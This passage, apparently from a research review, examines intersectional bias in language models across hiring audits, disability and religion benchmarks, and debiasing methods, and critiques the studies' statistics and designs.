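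The two studies' results also differed for GPT-3.5, which favored women in An and colleagues' study and men in Gao and colleagues'. One study had the model give a score and the other a yes or no, and they may have used different versions of the model. Audits of the same version can also conflict. According to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, two earlier résumé audits used the same version of ChatGPT 3.5, and one found extensive race and gender bias while the other found neither. An audit's result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and type of outcome, and may not hold for another employer's setup.

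A résumé without a name is not a neutral baseline for measuring gender bias. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a Gemini model rated one underqualified résumé lower with either a male or a female name than with no name, while a Claude model rated a well-qualified résumé higher with either. A tester who subtracted the nameless résumé's score from a named one's could mistake the effect of having any name for gender bias.

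### Disability awards on a CV

Names do not reveal disability, so Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, signalled it through other details on a CV. They added four items to the CV of a graduate student in computer science: a leadership award, a scholarship, a place on a panel and membership of a student association. All four mentioned either disability in general or one of five specific disabilities. GPT-4 then ranked the longer CV against the original for a research job.

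The longer CV contained everything in the original plus additional achievements, so a fair reader should have preferred it. But GPT-4 ranked it first in only 15 of 60 trials. Glazko and colleagues also tried a customized GPT-4 instructed to avoid ableism and apply principles of disability justice.

| Disability on the CV | Ranked first by GPT-4 (of 10) | Ranked first by customized GPT-4 (of 10) |
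|---|---|---|
| Disability (general) | 5 | 10 |
| Blind | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deaf | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |

The instructions helped greatly with deafness but not at all with depression. But ten trials are too few to rank the disabilities, since a result of 5 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. All the trials also used the same CV and job, so they show little about other applicants.

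Glazko and colleagues checked that GPT-4 did not penalize extra awards unrelated to disability, so added length does not explain the penalty for CVs that mentioned disability. The model may partly have penalized advocacy, since its explanations described such work as a distraction from technical research. But it also gave false reasons, such as faulting the CV that mentioned autism for weaker leadership experience, although that CV had an extra leadership award.

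Glazko and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not cover intersections. Its results may still be specific to disabled women, because the customized model used "her" for the candidate in one explanation. A disabled man's CV might get different results.

### Hiring dialogues in *ABLEIST*

*ABLEIST* is one of the few hiring studies to combine disability with other categories. It asked six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, to write a discussion between two hiring managers about a candidate. Each candidate was 35 years old with five years' experience as a teacher or software developer. The study combined three disabilities (blindness, cerebral palsy and autism) with gender, nationality and caste to make 47 profiles:

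47 profiles × 5 dialogues × 6 models × 2 jobs = 2,820 dialogues

The prompt also called for the candidate's probability of success, but the reported results concern what the managers said, so they are evidence about portrayal more than about who would get the job.

The study checked each dialogue for eight harms. Five are specific to disability:

- treating everyone with a disability as alike
- questioning a person's competence or independence (infantilization)
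- presenting technology as a way to "fix" a disability (technoableism)
- giving weight to other people's expected prejudice (anticipated ableism)
- assuming that the candidate needs rescuing (ability saviorism)

The other three can apply to any marginalized group: inspiration porn, superhumanization (crediting people with extraordinary abilities because of their identity) and tokenism (valuing them mainly for diversity).

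Four experts with disabilities helped refine the definitions. Three of the researchers then labeled dialogues independently, and after three rounds their agreement reached 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 labeled most of the dialogues. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on 60 dialogues that the researchers had labeled and held back for checking. GPT-5 was therefore a reasonably good substitute for the researchers, although the researchers' own agreement was lower for some harms, at only 0.48 for technoableism.

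At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of the dialogues about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% for the baseline profile. The baseline also carried a disability label, because its prompt stated the disability as "none". Some models then generated remarks that the candidate would not need costly accommodations, which counted as a harm.

The 99.7% figure also reflects a broad definition of harm. A conversation counts as harmful if it meets any one of the eight measures, even if one manager only hints at a harmful idea and the other opposes it. The prompt asked for an "elaborate back-and-forth discussion", which encourages the model to have one manager raise objections. In one example counted as technoableism, a GPT-4.1 manager says that "with the right tools" disabled candidates can be as productive as anyone else. Some readers would find this condescending and others supportive. A line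 from Llama 3.1 is less ambiguous: "she's blind, how will she manage a classroom and interact with students?"

Four common safety tools (Perspective, OpenAI's moderation tool, Microsoft's content safety service and Detoxify) flagged nothing and gave scores close to zero. They mainly detect hostile language, and the managers were polite.

#### The ceiling

*ABLEIST* reports that all five disability-specific measures reached 0.99 to 1.00 when a profile mentioned a disability. These measures record only whether a harm is present, so they could barely rise further even if the dialogues got worse. The paper therefore examines intersectional effects only in the other three measures.

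The study's averages show that this is not true of all five. Technoableism averaged 0.92 across the six models and reached 1.00 in Llama 3.1, so it had little or no room to rise. But infantilization averaged 0.71 and anticipated ableism 0.82. Only 5 of the 47 profiles lack a disability, too few to explain these lower averages. If the other 42 had all scored 0.99, the average would be at least 0.88. In Claude 3.7, infantilization averaged only 0.34.

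The table shows how much five of the measures changed when the prompt added a marginalized gender ("woman" or "transgender"), a marginalized caste ("Dalit") or both to a disability.

| Measure | Gender added | Caste added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspiration porn | +4% | −3% | +51% |
| Tokenism | +24% | +42% | +51% |
| Superhumanization | +8% | +20% | +10% |
| Infantilization | −3% | +5% | 0% |
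| Anticipated ableism | +1% | +4% | −8% |

*ABLEIST* emphasizes an increase of 10 to 51%, which matches the first three rows of the last column, where the prompt adds two labels at once. Infantilization and anticipated ableism could also have risen but did not, so harm did not increase on every measure. Leaving these two measures out makes the accumulation of disadvantage look more general than it was.

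For the measures that really were at the ceiling, a tester could count harmful statements or rate their severity. A dialogue with one condescending remark would then score differently from one with ten.

#### The missing profiles

*ABLEIST* concludes that harms are "not simply additive but compounded". It cannot test this for disability and gender, because every profile with a gender also has a disability. Tokenism may rise for a disabled woman because the models treat any woman in software as a diversity hire. In that case, the effect of gender would add to the effect of disability.

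The design does allow this test for caste. Two of the profiles describe a Brahmin and a Dalit with no disability, so the difference between them could be compared with the difference between disabled Brahmins and disabled Dalits. The published comparisons do not use these two profiles, which have 60 dialogues each, enough to detect a large interaction but not a moderate one.

The figures can instead test whether gender and caste interact among disabled candidates. Without an interaction, the separate changes of +4% and −3% in inspiration porn would combine to about +1%, but the reported change is +51%. This is probably a real interaction, because each group contains at least 180 dialogues. However, the prompts that specify a caste also set the job in India, so gender may interact with the setting rather than with caste. Comparing the results for disabled Brahmin women would help separate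 the two.

The same calculation is not possible for tokenism and superhumanization because their published percentages conflict. For superhumanization, adding a marginalized gender raised the score by 8%, and then adding "Dalit" raised it by another 17%. The two steps compound to an increase of about 26%, but the study reports 10% for the two labels combined.

### Religion in decisions

None of the hiring studies above varies religion, and *ABLEIST* lists it as a category for future work. *Moral Safety in LLMs* comes closer by crossing three genders with five "races", one of which is "Muslim". Each of its 100 everyday dilemmas had two options, one of which was better for a particular person in the story. The model first chose without being told anyone's identity. The net bias for a group is how often revealing that the person belonged to it changed the decision in their favor, minus how often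 it changed the decision against them.

When identities were stated outright, Muslims had a slightly favorable average of +2.2 percentage points, compared with +2.8 for White people and +1.9 for Black people. In DeepSeek-V3.2, Muslim men fared 14.6 points worse than Muslim women. In that model's main results for all five groups together, men fared at most 6.3 points worse than women.

The difference of 14.6 points is only weak evidence of an interaction, because it could easily arise by chance. The published uncertainties for men and women in this model imply a standard error of about 3.7 points for each gender. Muslims make up one fifth of each gender's data, so the standard error is about 8 points for Muslim men or Muslim women alone, and about 12 points for the difference between them.

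The main experiment varied how the models learned a person's identity. In one condition, they had to work out each person's gender and race by solving a logic puzzle. Decisions against the person then became 4.4 points more common, while decisions in the person's favor rose by only 0.9 points. If the puzzle had merely confused the models, both should have risen about equally. The shift also remained when the study counted only correctly solved puzzles.

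This supports the earlier prediction that models are more cautious with explicit labels than with indirect cues. But a logic puzzle is an unusual way to learn someone's identity, and the study did not include disability.

A résumé audit could test religion and disability together without stating either outright. Each résumé would list either the Hindu students' association or the chess club from the earlier example, and either an award for blind students or a general award, giving the four versions needed.

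Detecting an interaction can require a large number of résumés. In An and colleagues' study, the interaction in interview rates was 1.7 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, a tester would need about 25,000 independent decisions for each of the four résumé versions. Using the same résumés in all four versions would reduce this number, because differences in the applicants' qualifications would cancel out.

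## Whether reducing bias in one category reduces it in combinations

A developer who finds gender and religion gaps in a hiring model can try to reduce them, a process called debiasing. Most debiasing methods treat one category at a time and may or may not help people described by several.

Suppose a model screens equal numbers of Christian men, Christian women, Hindu men and Hindu women. It selects men 10 percentage points more often than women, and Christians 10 points more often than Hindus. Debiasing then reduces both gaps to 2 points and leaves the overall selection rate at 40%. All three outcomes in the table fit that description.

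| | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian men | 50% | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Christian women | 40% | 40% | 48% | 58% |
| Hindu men | 40% | 40% | 48% | 58% |
| Hindu women | 30% | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Hindu women start 10 points below the overall rate and end up 2 points below it in outcome A, 10 in B and 20 in C. Comparing them only with Christian men would hide the differences between these outcomes. With four groups of equal size, the gap between Hindu women and Christian men always equals the gender gap plus the religion gap, so it falls from 20 points to 4 in every outcome.

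Outcomes B and C are unusual because they require Christian men to do badly too. A more likely reason for a combined gap to persist is that the developer measured scores for only one label at a time. Training a model on prompts about "a woman" and "a Hindu applicant" could correct both of those scores without changing the score for "a Hindu woman".

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a "debiasing paradox", in which helping a group worsens the position of its most marginalized members. In its example, being a woman and caring for children are correlated, and both can lower pay. An employer could therefore narrow the gender pay gap by raising pay mostly for women without children, which would leave mothers further behind other women.

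### Early tests on intersectional groups

The most direct tests date from 2021 and 2022 and use older text classifiers and word vectors, not chatbots. In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021) compared two debiasing methods. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a simple program to guess a person's group from the model's internal vectors, removes the information the program relied on, and repeats. Constrained training limits how far the model's performance for any group may differ from its overall performance. It alternates between adjusting the model and raising the penalty for groups that exceed the limit.

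One task was to detect hate speech on Twitter. The data labelled each tweet's author by gender, race, age and location, with two values for each. Subramanian and colleagues applied both methods to the 8 single-category groups, to the 16 groups defined by all four labels, and to all 80 groups that one or more of the labels can define. For each group, they compared the share of hateful tweets that the model detected with the share it detected overall. The table shows the gaps across all 80 groups for models chosen to lose no more than 5% of their predictive performance.

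| Method | Groups treated | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | none | 0.102 | 0.338 |
| INLP | single categories | 0.079 | 0.333 |
| INLP | full intersections | 0.083 | 0.312 |
| INLP | all 80 | 0.086 | 0.453 |
| Constrained training | single categories | 0.048 | 0.230 |
| Constrained training | full intersections | 0.063 | 0.254 |
| Constrained training | all 80 | 0.059 | 0.135 |

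Debiasing for single categories reduced the average gap with both INLP and constrained training. With INLP, it barely changed the largest gap, and debiasing for all 80 groups made that gap larger than it was with no debiasing. Constrained training on all 80 groups cut the largest gap by more than half.

The other task was to tell nurses from surgeons by their online biographies, with gender and the wealth of the person's country as categories. Constraining only the single categories worked best there, reducing the largest gap from 0.350 to 0.134, compared with 0.225 for constraining the full intersections. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* cites the study as evidence that single-category methods are prone to gerrymandering, but only some of these results fit that claim. The largest gaps are also noisy. The hate speech test had about 5,000 tweets for 16 full intersections,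 and only the hateful tweets count toward the gap.

Lalor, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP*, debiased models for gender and then tested them on ten tasks for bias across up to five categories (gender, race, age, income and education). In one task, BERT predicted from people's writing how good they were with numbers. Before debiasing, its largest gap was 0.03 for gender alone, 0.15 for combinations of three categories and 0.30 for combinations of all five. After gender debiasing, the gaps were 0.03, 0.15 and 0.32.

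Lalor and colleagues conclude that current methods do little to reduce intersectional bias. But in one task, debiasing reduced neither the gender gap nor the gap for combinations, so the result can't show whether a successful reduction in one category would carry over to combinations. In another task, about Reddit users' personality types, BERT's gender gap fell slightly, from 0.07 to 0.06, and the gap for combinations of gender and age fell from 0.11 to 0.06. Gaps also tend to grow as categories are added, even when the categories don't interact.

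Neither study included religion or disability.

### Side effects on other categories

Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022) included religion in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*. They trained classifiers on about 404,000 online comments to detect toxicity, and used a form of constrained training to reduce gender, race or religion bias. Their bias score adds up the differences between each group's error rates and the overall error rates, so a lower score means less bias.

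| Category treated | Gender bias | Race bias | Religion bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.36 | 65.98 | 41.16 |
| Gender | 5.53 | 47.79 | 26.54 |
| Race | 7.78 | 39.58 | 34.95 |
| Religion | 11.26 | 66.53 | 26.41 |

Debiasing for gender reduced religion bias almost as much as debiasing for religion did, but debiasing for religion slightly increased gender and race bias. The classifier may have learned to treat any mention of identity as a sign of toxicity, in which case correcting this for gender could also reduce religion bias. That would not explain why debiasing for religion did not reduce gender or race bias.

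In word vectors, reducing bias in one category could undo most of the benefit of reducing it in another. Cheng and colleagues removed the directions in the vectors that corresponded to each category, then measured how far identity words were from stereotypes, with a greater distance meaning less bias. Removing the religion direction raised the distance from 0.859 to 0.937, but removing the gender direction first and then the religion direction raised it to only 0.865. Removing both at once raised it to 0.941, so a developer who wants to reduce bias in several categories should probably address them together.

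Even after joint treatment, the toxicity classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments more often if they carried both a race label and a gender label, such as "black" and "male", than if they carried only one. However, a comment with both of these labels is not necessarily about a Black man. One example in the dataset mentions men and women in one sentence and Black and Hispanic voters in another.

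*Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* provides more direct evidence that combining single-category treatments can increase intersectional bias. When the researchers added or averaged the gender and race directions and removed the result, the word vectors had more intersectional bias than with no treatment. The paper's own method, JoSEC, combines the directions nonlinearly to estimate one for the intersection, and it reduced intersectional bias the most. The researchers tested only gender and race in combination, and tested religion separately.

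Newer studies have looked at side effects in more models, but mostly one category at a time. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four bias-reduction methods to ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each of the 160 runs treated one category (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four. The score for the treated category improved significantly in only 20.6% of runs, while 31.5% of the scores for untreated categories got significantly worse.

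A worse score in this study does not always mean more bias, because the score also depends on how coherent the model is:

score = coherence × min(stereotype preference, 100 − stereotype preference) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of items in which the model prefers a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one. Stereotype preference is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. If coherence falls from 90 to 80 while stereotype preference stays at 60, the combined score drops from 72 to 64, although the model is no more biased. Religion had the largest side effects in both directions, but it had only 78 items, so one item changes stereotype preference by 1.3 points.

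In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training against gender or race bias mostly reduced bias in other categories too, including disability. They trained models to make the same predictions when only a gender or race label changed, then tested other categories with pairs of sentences. The scores below are the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 is again ideal.

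| Model | Religion before | Religion after | Disability before | Disability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.4 | 43.8 | 61.7 | 58.3 |
| ALBERT | 59.1 | 50.5 | 86.7 | 75.0 |
| TinyBERT | 31.4 | 33.3 | 56.7 | 48.3 |
| CamemBERT (French) | 65.2 | 62.6 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| FrALBERT (French) | 72.2 | 65.2 | 42.4 | 48.5 |

Religion scores moved closer to 50 in all five models, and disability scores did so in four. In CamemBERT, disability bias, measured as the distance from 50, more than doubled. The percentages fit a set of about 66 sentence pairs, so the change is about 10 pairs. Racial bias, which Lan and colleagues had tried to reduce, also got worse in that model, with the score moving from 53.0 to 41.7.

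Training models in general ways of reasoning may transfer to new categories better than training them on particular labels. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, taught models techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, and bias in categories outside the training fell by up to 14.8%. Instructing a model to be fair is less dependable. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested such instructions on categories including religion and age, and none worked consistently across models.

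None of these results shows whether reducing bias in one category also reduces bias against blind Hindu women. Some studies leave out combinations even when their benchmark includes them. *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used 2,118 questions from BBQ's nine single categories, including religion and disability, but excluded the benchmark's two intersectional sets.

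### Neutral examples before the prompt

Magee and colleagues tried a correction on "A disabled Muslim man", a prompt that combined gender, religion and disability and had the lowest sentiment score of any prompt in the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. They placed three neutral examples about "a person" before it, a technique known as few-shot prompting. The average score rose from 0.118 to 0.478, close to the 0.504 for "a person".

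The result comes from only ten passages. With scores between 0 and 1, the standard error could be as high as 0.16, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. More importantly, the new passages followed the examples very closely. A model that copies a pleasant story about someone else will get a good sentiment score without portraying disabled Muslim men any better. Testers could detect this by measuring how much of the text repeats the examples and checking whether it still describes the man in the prompt.

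### Three ways to choose which groups to treat

A developer can try to reduce bias in single categories, in every combination, or only for the worst-off groups, after a search to find them. The figures below show how much work each option takes with Magee and colleagues' set of labels and 800 passages for each prompt. The search first generates 100 passages for every prompt, then 800 new ones for each of the 20 lowest-scoring prompts.

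| Policy | Passages to test | Training data needed | Main ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single categories | 15,200 | Examples for each label | Misses interactions; one treatment can undo another |
| Every combination | 224,000 | Examples for each combination | Too little data per group; may damage the model |
| Worst-off groups | 44,000 | Examples for the groups found | Misses groups or flags them by chance |

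Debiasing every combination offers the most protection in principle, because limiting the differences between intersections also limits the differences between category averages, but it can remove too much information. In the hate speech test, a simple version of INLP removed 80 dimensions from the model's vectors in each round, one for each group, and the model's performance dropped sharply after four rounds. Subramanian and colleagues avoided this drop by removing only the main direction in each round.

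Searching for interactions takes less work, but it requires enough data for every group. Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of known size in artificial data, and their additive test detected 84% of them. The more common comparison with each single label detected only 32%, even after they corrected its significance test. Their main sample of 10,000 imaginary people, which included religion but not disability, was too small to reveal an interaction between caste and class. But when they then generated matched descriptions that differed in those two categories, they found the interaction in 12 of 13 open models.

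A test for interactions can also miss some of the worst-off groups. "A disabled Muslim man" had one of the lowest scores in the GPT study but fit the additive prediction, so the test would not flag it. Developers should rank groups by their scores, then use the additive prediction to decide how to reduce the bias. If a low score matches the prediction, reducing bias in the single categories together may be enough. If it is well below the prediction, the training data should include that combination.

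The sensible approach that takes the least work is to reduce bias in the single categories together, then search for groups that still score badly. The developer has to repeat the search with new prompts after each round of bias reduction, because raising one group's score can lower another's.

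## Why religion and disability are studied less than race and gender

A bias test can only detect bad treatment of the groups its prompts describe. Most tests describe people by gender, and many also by race, but far fewer mention religion or disability.

### Counts of papers and test items

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems published over ten years at four leading venues. They recorded which categories each paper studied, and one paper could count toward several.

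| Category | Papers | Share of the 189 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 151 | 80% |
| Race or ethnicity | 57 | 30% |
| Age | 39 | 21% |
| Religion | 36 | 19% |
| Nationality | 25 | 13% |

The biggest gap in the number of papers is between gender and every other category, and race is closer to religion than to gender. Ghosh and Wilson give no total for disability, but it probably appeared in fewer than 25 papers, since they name nationality as one of the most studied categories.

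Of the 151 papers that cover gender, 34 are described as studying its intersection with race, 59 as studying its intersection with other categories, and 58 as looking at gender alone. Since these groups account for every gender paper, "intersection" here seems to mean any paper that covers gender and something else, even if it tests the two separately. Probably far fewer papers test combinations.

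Another count puts religion's share of the research far lower. *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied* (Carty, Fulda and Reade, 2026) reviewed over 12,000 papers on bias in language models. Only 0.2% of over 12,000 papers address religious bias, according to a Baylor University press release, *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), which apparently refers to the same review. That would be about 24 papers, fewer than Ghosh and Wilson found among 189, so the two reviews must have used different criteria. The lower figure may include only papers that are mainly about religion. For comparison, *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) covered 304 papers on gender bias alone.

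Researchers disagree about whether religion is neglected. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024) describes biases related to race and religion as "widely studied", whereas *Divine LLaMAs* (2024) finds that religion has received relatively little attention in language research, mostly in work on hate speech and stereotypes.

Test datasets are similarly uneven in the categories they cover. Esiobu and colleagues compared six datasets' coverage of 12 categories. Their own extension of HolisticBias covers 11, including religion and disability, but none of the other five covers more than six. They also note that bias tests often cover a single category, most commonly binary gender.

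ComFair's stereotype recognition task starts from 2,468 items about race and 1,960 about gender, but only 599 about disability and 477 about religion. Socioeconomic status is also a large category, with 2,694 items. Each of ComFair's two text-generation tasks starts from over 500 prompts about religion and none about disability, although their source, HolisticBias, has many disability terms. Zhang and colleagues never combine religion with disability in one item.

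### Existing datasets and the focus on gender

The best-documented explanation is that gender is easy to study. Ghosh and Wilson report that when researchers explain why they chose gender, they most often cite large datasets that already label it. But of the 151 papers on gender, 138 considered only men and women, often because the available data had no other labels.

Later datasets can inherit the proportions of earlier ones. BBQ, one of ComFair's sources, has 1.30 times as many items about disability as about religion. In ComFair, the ratio is 1.26 for recognition and 1.30 for selection. The close match suggests that ComFair has few items on disability and religion mainly because BBQ does, not because Zhang and colleagues considered these categories less important.

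A lack of data explains less than it used to about why religion is understudied. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* that four widely used bias datasets, including BBQ, contain a section on religion. All four date from 2022 or earlier, yet relatively few papers examine religion in depth.

Researchers also use gender as a test case for new methods and leave other categories for future work. Ghosh and Wilson quote papers in which researchers expect their results on gender to be relevant to other biases. The debiasing experiments described earlier make this doubtful, because reducing bias in one category often failed to reduce it in the others and sometimes increased it.

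Ghosh and Wilson make a related argument, that researchers study what people in Western countries debate. The neglect of caste supports this. Caste is a major source of discrimination in India, but they name only two papers in their collection that studied it. Public debate explains the neglect of disability less well, since many Western countries have had laws against disability discrimination for decades.

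### Explanations with less evidence

Several other explanations are plausible, but the evidence that they influenced researchers' choices is thin or missing.

Disability may be studied less partly because it is harder to test. A tester can signal gender or race by changing the name on a résumé, but signaling disability takes more work, as in Glazko and colleagues' test. This explanation fits religion less well, because many names suggest a religion.

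A lack of official statistics may help explain why researchers study religion less. Of Ghosh and Wilson's 189 papers, 37 studied gender and occupations, and such studies often compare a model's output with US employment data. The US Census Bureau does not ask people about their religion, so a similar comparison for Hindu women is much harder. Kirk and colleagues, for example, had to make their own rough estimate of the number of Buddhist monks. But US agencies publish employment figures for disabled people, so a lack of statistics can't explain why researchers seldom study disability.

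Privacy law does not explain well why religion is studied less than race. The European Union's data protection law treats information about religion and health as sensitive, which may discourage researchers from collecting it, but it treats information about race the same way. Such laws also cover only data about real people, so they don't apply to a prompt about an imaginary blind woman.

Disability covers many conditions, so a thorough test needs many labels and may have few results for each. In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) criticize earlier datasets for covering only a few disabilities, mostly autism and related conditions. The need for so many labels may well discourage researchers, although race and religion also include many groups. Small samples are also less of a problem in tests of language models than in studies of people.

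Some studies of race may also cover religion without being counted as research on religion. According to *With a Grain of SALT*, many studies examine the two together, which makes it hard to tell which of them a bias comes from. *Moral Safety in LLMs*, for example, lists "Muslim" as one of five races. The practice is well documented, but nobody seems to have counted how many studies of religion are missed because of it.

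A final possible reason is that few disabled people or members of religious minorities help design tests and label data. The evidence for this is indirect. Much of the new work on religion comes from a consortium of four religious universities (Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva), which suggests that researchers are more likely to test a category when it matters to them. Members also contributed questions that others might not have thought of, such as the Jewish contributions on how to deal with an employer's dress code. All four universities are Christian or Jewish, so their researchers may be less likely to notice what a test misses about Hindus or Muslims.

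### Answers to questions about disability

*AccessEval* is one of the broadest tests of disability bias alone. Panda and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write 234 everyday questions in six fields, including finance and healthcare. They made a version of each question for each of nine types of disability, which gave 2,106 pairs. One neutral question asks how parents can support their children's education at home, and its counterpart asks about children with vision impairments.

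Panda and colleagues gave both versions to 21 models and scored the answers for tone with VADER, for regard with a classifier, and for accuracy and usefulness with another language model. The table shows the share of pairs in which the answer about disability scored at least 5% worse than the neutral one.

| Disability | Worse tone | Worse regard | Worse quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 67% | 61% | 42% |
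| Mobility | 62% | 63% | 42% |
| Speech | 60% | 56% | 48% |
| Vision | 52% | 61% | 37% |
| Mental health and behavioral | 44% | 47% | 37% |

The 67% for hearing means that the tone was worse in 67% of pairs. The paper incorrectly describes this as the answers being 67% more negative.

The percentages also need a baseline, because even if mentioning a disability made no difference and scores varied only by chance, the answer about disability would score worse in up to half of the pairs. The 44% for mental health is no evidence of a worse tone, but the 67% for hearing probably is. The quality scores are harder to interpret because they run only from 1 to 10, so many pairs may tie. If 42% of answers got worse and 40% got better, the label would have had little overall effect, but if only 10% got better, the effect would be large. Publishing both shares would show which was the case.

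A lower quality score might also mean that the second question is harder, since advising parents of a child with a vision impairment takes specialized knowledge that general homework advice does not. These parents would still get worse help, but the remedy would be better information about disability rather than correcting a bias against disabled people.

The errors that Panda and colleagues found are more convincing than the percentages. Models recommended captions and sign language interpreters to people with visual impairments, and screen readers to people with hearing impairments. One answer included an invented credit card program for people with mental health conditions. Larger models tended to make fewer factual errors, but their tone and regard did not improve. However, few of the models tested had more than 30 billion parameters.

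Because *AccessEval* varies only disability, it can't show whether a blind woman gets worse advice than a blind man. Its paired questions would be easy to extend, for instance by asking about "daughters with vision impairments" and "sons with vision impairments" and adding a neutral version of each.

### From violent stereotypes to religious advice

Early research on religion in language models focused on hostile stereotypes. Israelsen and colleagues report that Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) found that 66% of GPT-3's completions about Muslims referred to violence, compared with 5 to 15% for other religious groups. Hemmatian and colleagues later found the same association in models that OpenAI had trained to avoid it.

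*Divine LLaMAs* later studied the emotions that models attribute to followers of different religions. The models stereotyped Eastern religions and refused unusually often when the prompt concerned Judaism or Islam, according to a summary in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026). Refusal rates can therefore differ between religions even when a model writes nothing hostile about any of them.

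#### Advice on changing religion

Israelsen and colleagues asked 20 models for advice on converting from one religion to another. The imaginary user had belonged to the first religion for life and now felt drawn to the second. With 14 religious categories, including atheist and agnostic, the test needed this many answers:

14 × 13 ordered pairs × 20 models = 3,640

GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). The preference for a religion is then:

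preference = mean rating for joining it − mean rating for leaving it

On average, the models favored Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs most, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics least. Every model treated some religions differently from others, and Grok 4.20 did so most. In a check on 28 answers, GPT-5.4's rating was within one point of the human consensus 88% of the time.

Individual models often differed widely from the averages. Buddhism looked neutral on average across the 20 models, but GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavored it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored it. A buyer who wants to know how one model advises Buddhists would therefore learn little from the overall ranking. Differences between religions explained 30% of the variation in ratings, and differences in how models treated particular religions explained another 21%.

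Israelsen and colleagues choose not to call these differences bias. Some religions do not accept converts, so a model may have good reason to be less encouraging about conversion. In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user that former Jehovah's Witnesses report serious psychological harm from leaving. This warning could be prejudice or useful information, depending on whether it is true and whether the model gives similar warnings about comparable groups.

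This test specifies each user's religion but not their gender or whether they have a disability. A model might bring up the role of women when a woman considers joining a conservative religion but not when a man does, or suggest faith healing only to a disabled user. Running every prompt once for a woman and once for a man would require 7,280 answers, which is feasible for a test of this kind.

#### Answers that leave religion out

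Wingate and colleagues tested whether models bring up religion. They asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty. Most of the questions came from real conversations with ChatGPT. An answer counted as religious if it mentioned any religion, religious leader or religious practice, including meditation. On average, only 8.4% of answers met this definition.

Wingate and colleagues surveyed 1,125 American adults, who on average thought an answer would "maybe" refer to religion. But the survey asked about a conversation between two people, who may know each other's beliefs, rather than a chatbot's answer to a stranger.

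The test also exaggerates the gap because Wingate and colleagues kept only the 150 of 343 questions on which people's expectations and the models' answers differed most. The full set is more informative. Across all 343 questions, the correlation between how strongly people expected religion and how often models mentioned it was only 0.26, so models often leave religion out where people would expect it. It is unclear which topics are worst, because religion is rarer in answers about grief than about abstract questions according to the abstract, but the reverse is true according to the results section.

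This finding makes the null label for religion harder to interpret. If a model treats a user with no stated religion as secular, a prompt about "a blind woman" is in effect about a blind secular woman. Adding "Hindu" might then change the answer considerably, even if the model would give the same advice to a Christian or a Muslim. Comparing several religious labels with each other and with the null label would separate the effect of being Hindu from the effect of mentioning religion.

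#### Religion in financial advice

*When Personalization Becomes Bias* examined the opposite problem, religious language where a client may not want it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok wrote advice about stocks, houses and life insurance in 432 conversations. The adviser and the client could each be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion, which gives 16 pairings. Only 12 to 18% of the advice was free of religious bias by the study's definition.

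When the adviser and the client shared a religion, the advice nearly always mentioned it. Even clients with no stated religion often received advice that appealed to the adviser's faith. These results concern how the advice was worded, since the study did not test whether the models recommended different investments. The prompts stated a religion in 15 of the 16 pairings, so there was a reason for the advice to mention it. A Muslim client who wants to avoid interest may welcome advice that takes religion into account.

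Wingate and colleagues' test and the financial study use nearly opposite standards. A model that never mentioned religion would get the worst possible score on Wingate's test but look unbiased in the financial study. Religion may be more relevant to a question about grief than to one about stocks, but users also differ in whether they want it mentioned. A tester who measures only how often a model mentions religion can't tell whether it does so for the users who want it.

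### Religion combined with other categories

The new tests of conversion advice, the omission of religion, and financial advice mostly compare how models treat different faiths. They do not show how models treat people of a particular faith and gender, or people of a particular faith who have a disability. A few studies do combine religion with another category.

*Religious Bias Landscape in Language and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) examines religion together with gender, age and nationality. A study summarized in CSDE's *Tom Publishes Article on Religion and Racial Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had models write sermons for clergy of different races and religions. The sermons for evangelical Protestant pastors were easier to read than those for rabbis and imams. The summary does not mention whether this difference varied with the clergy's race, which a test for an interaction would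 need to show.

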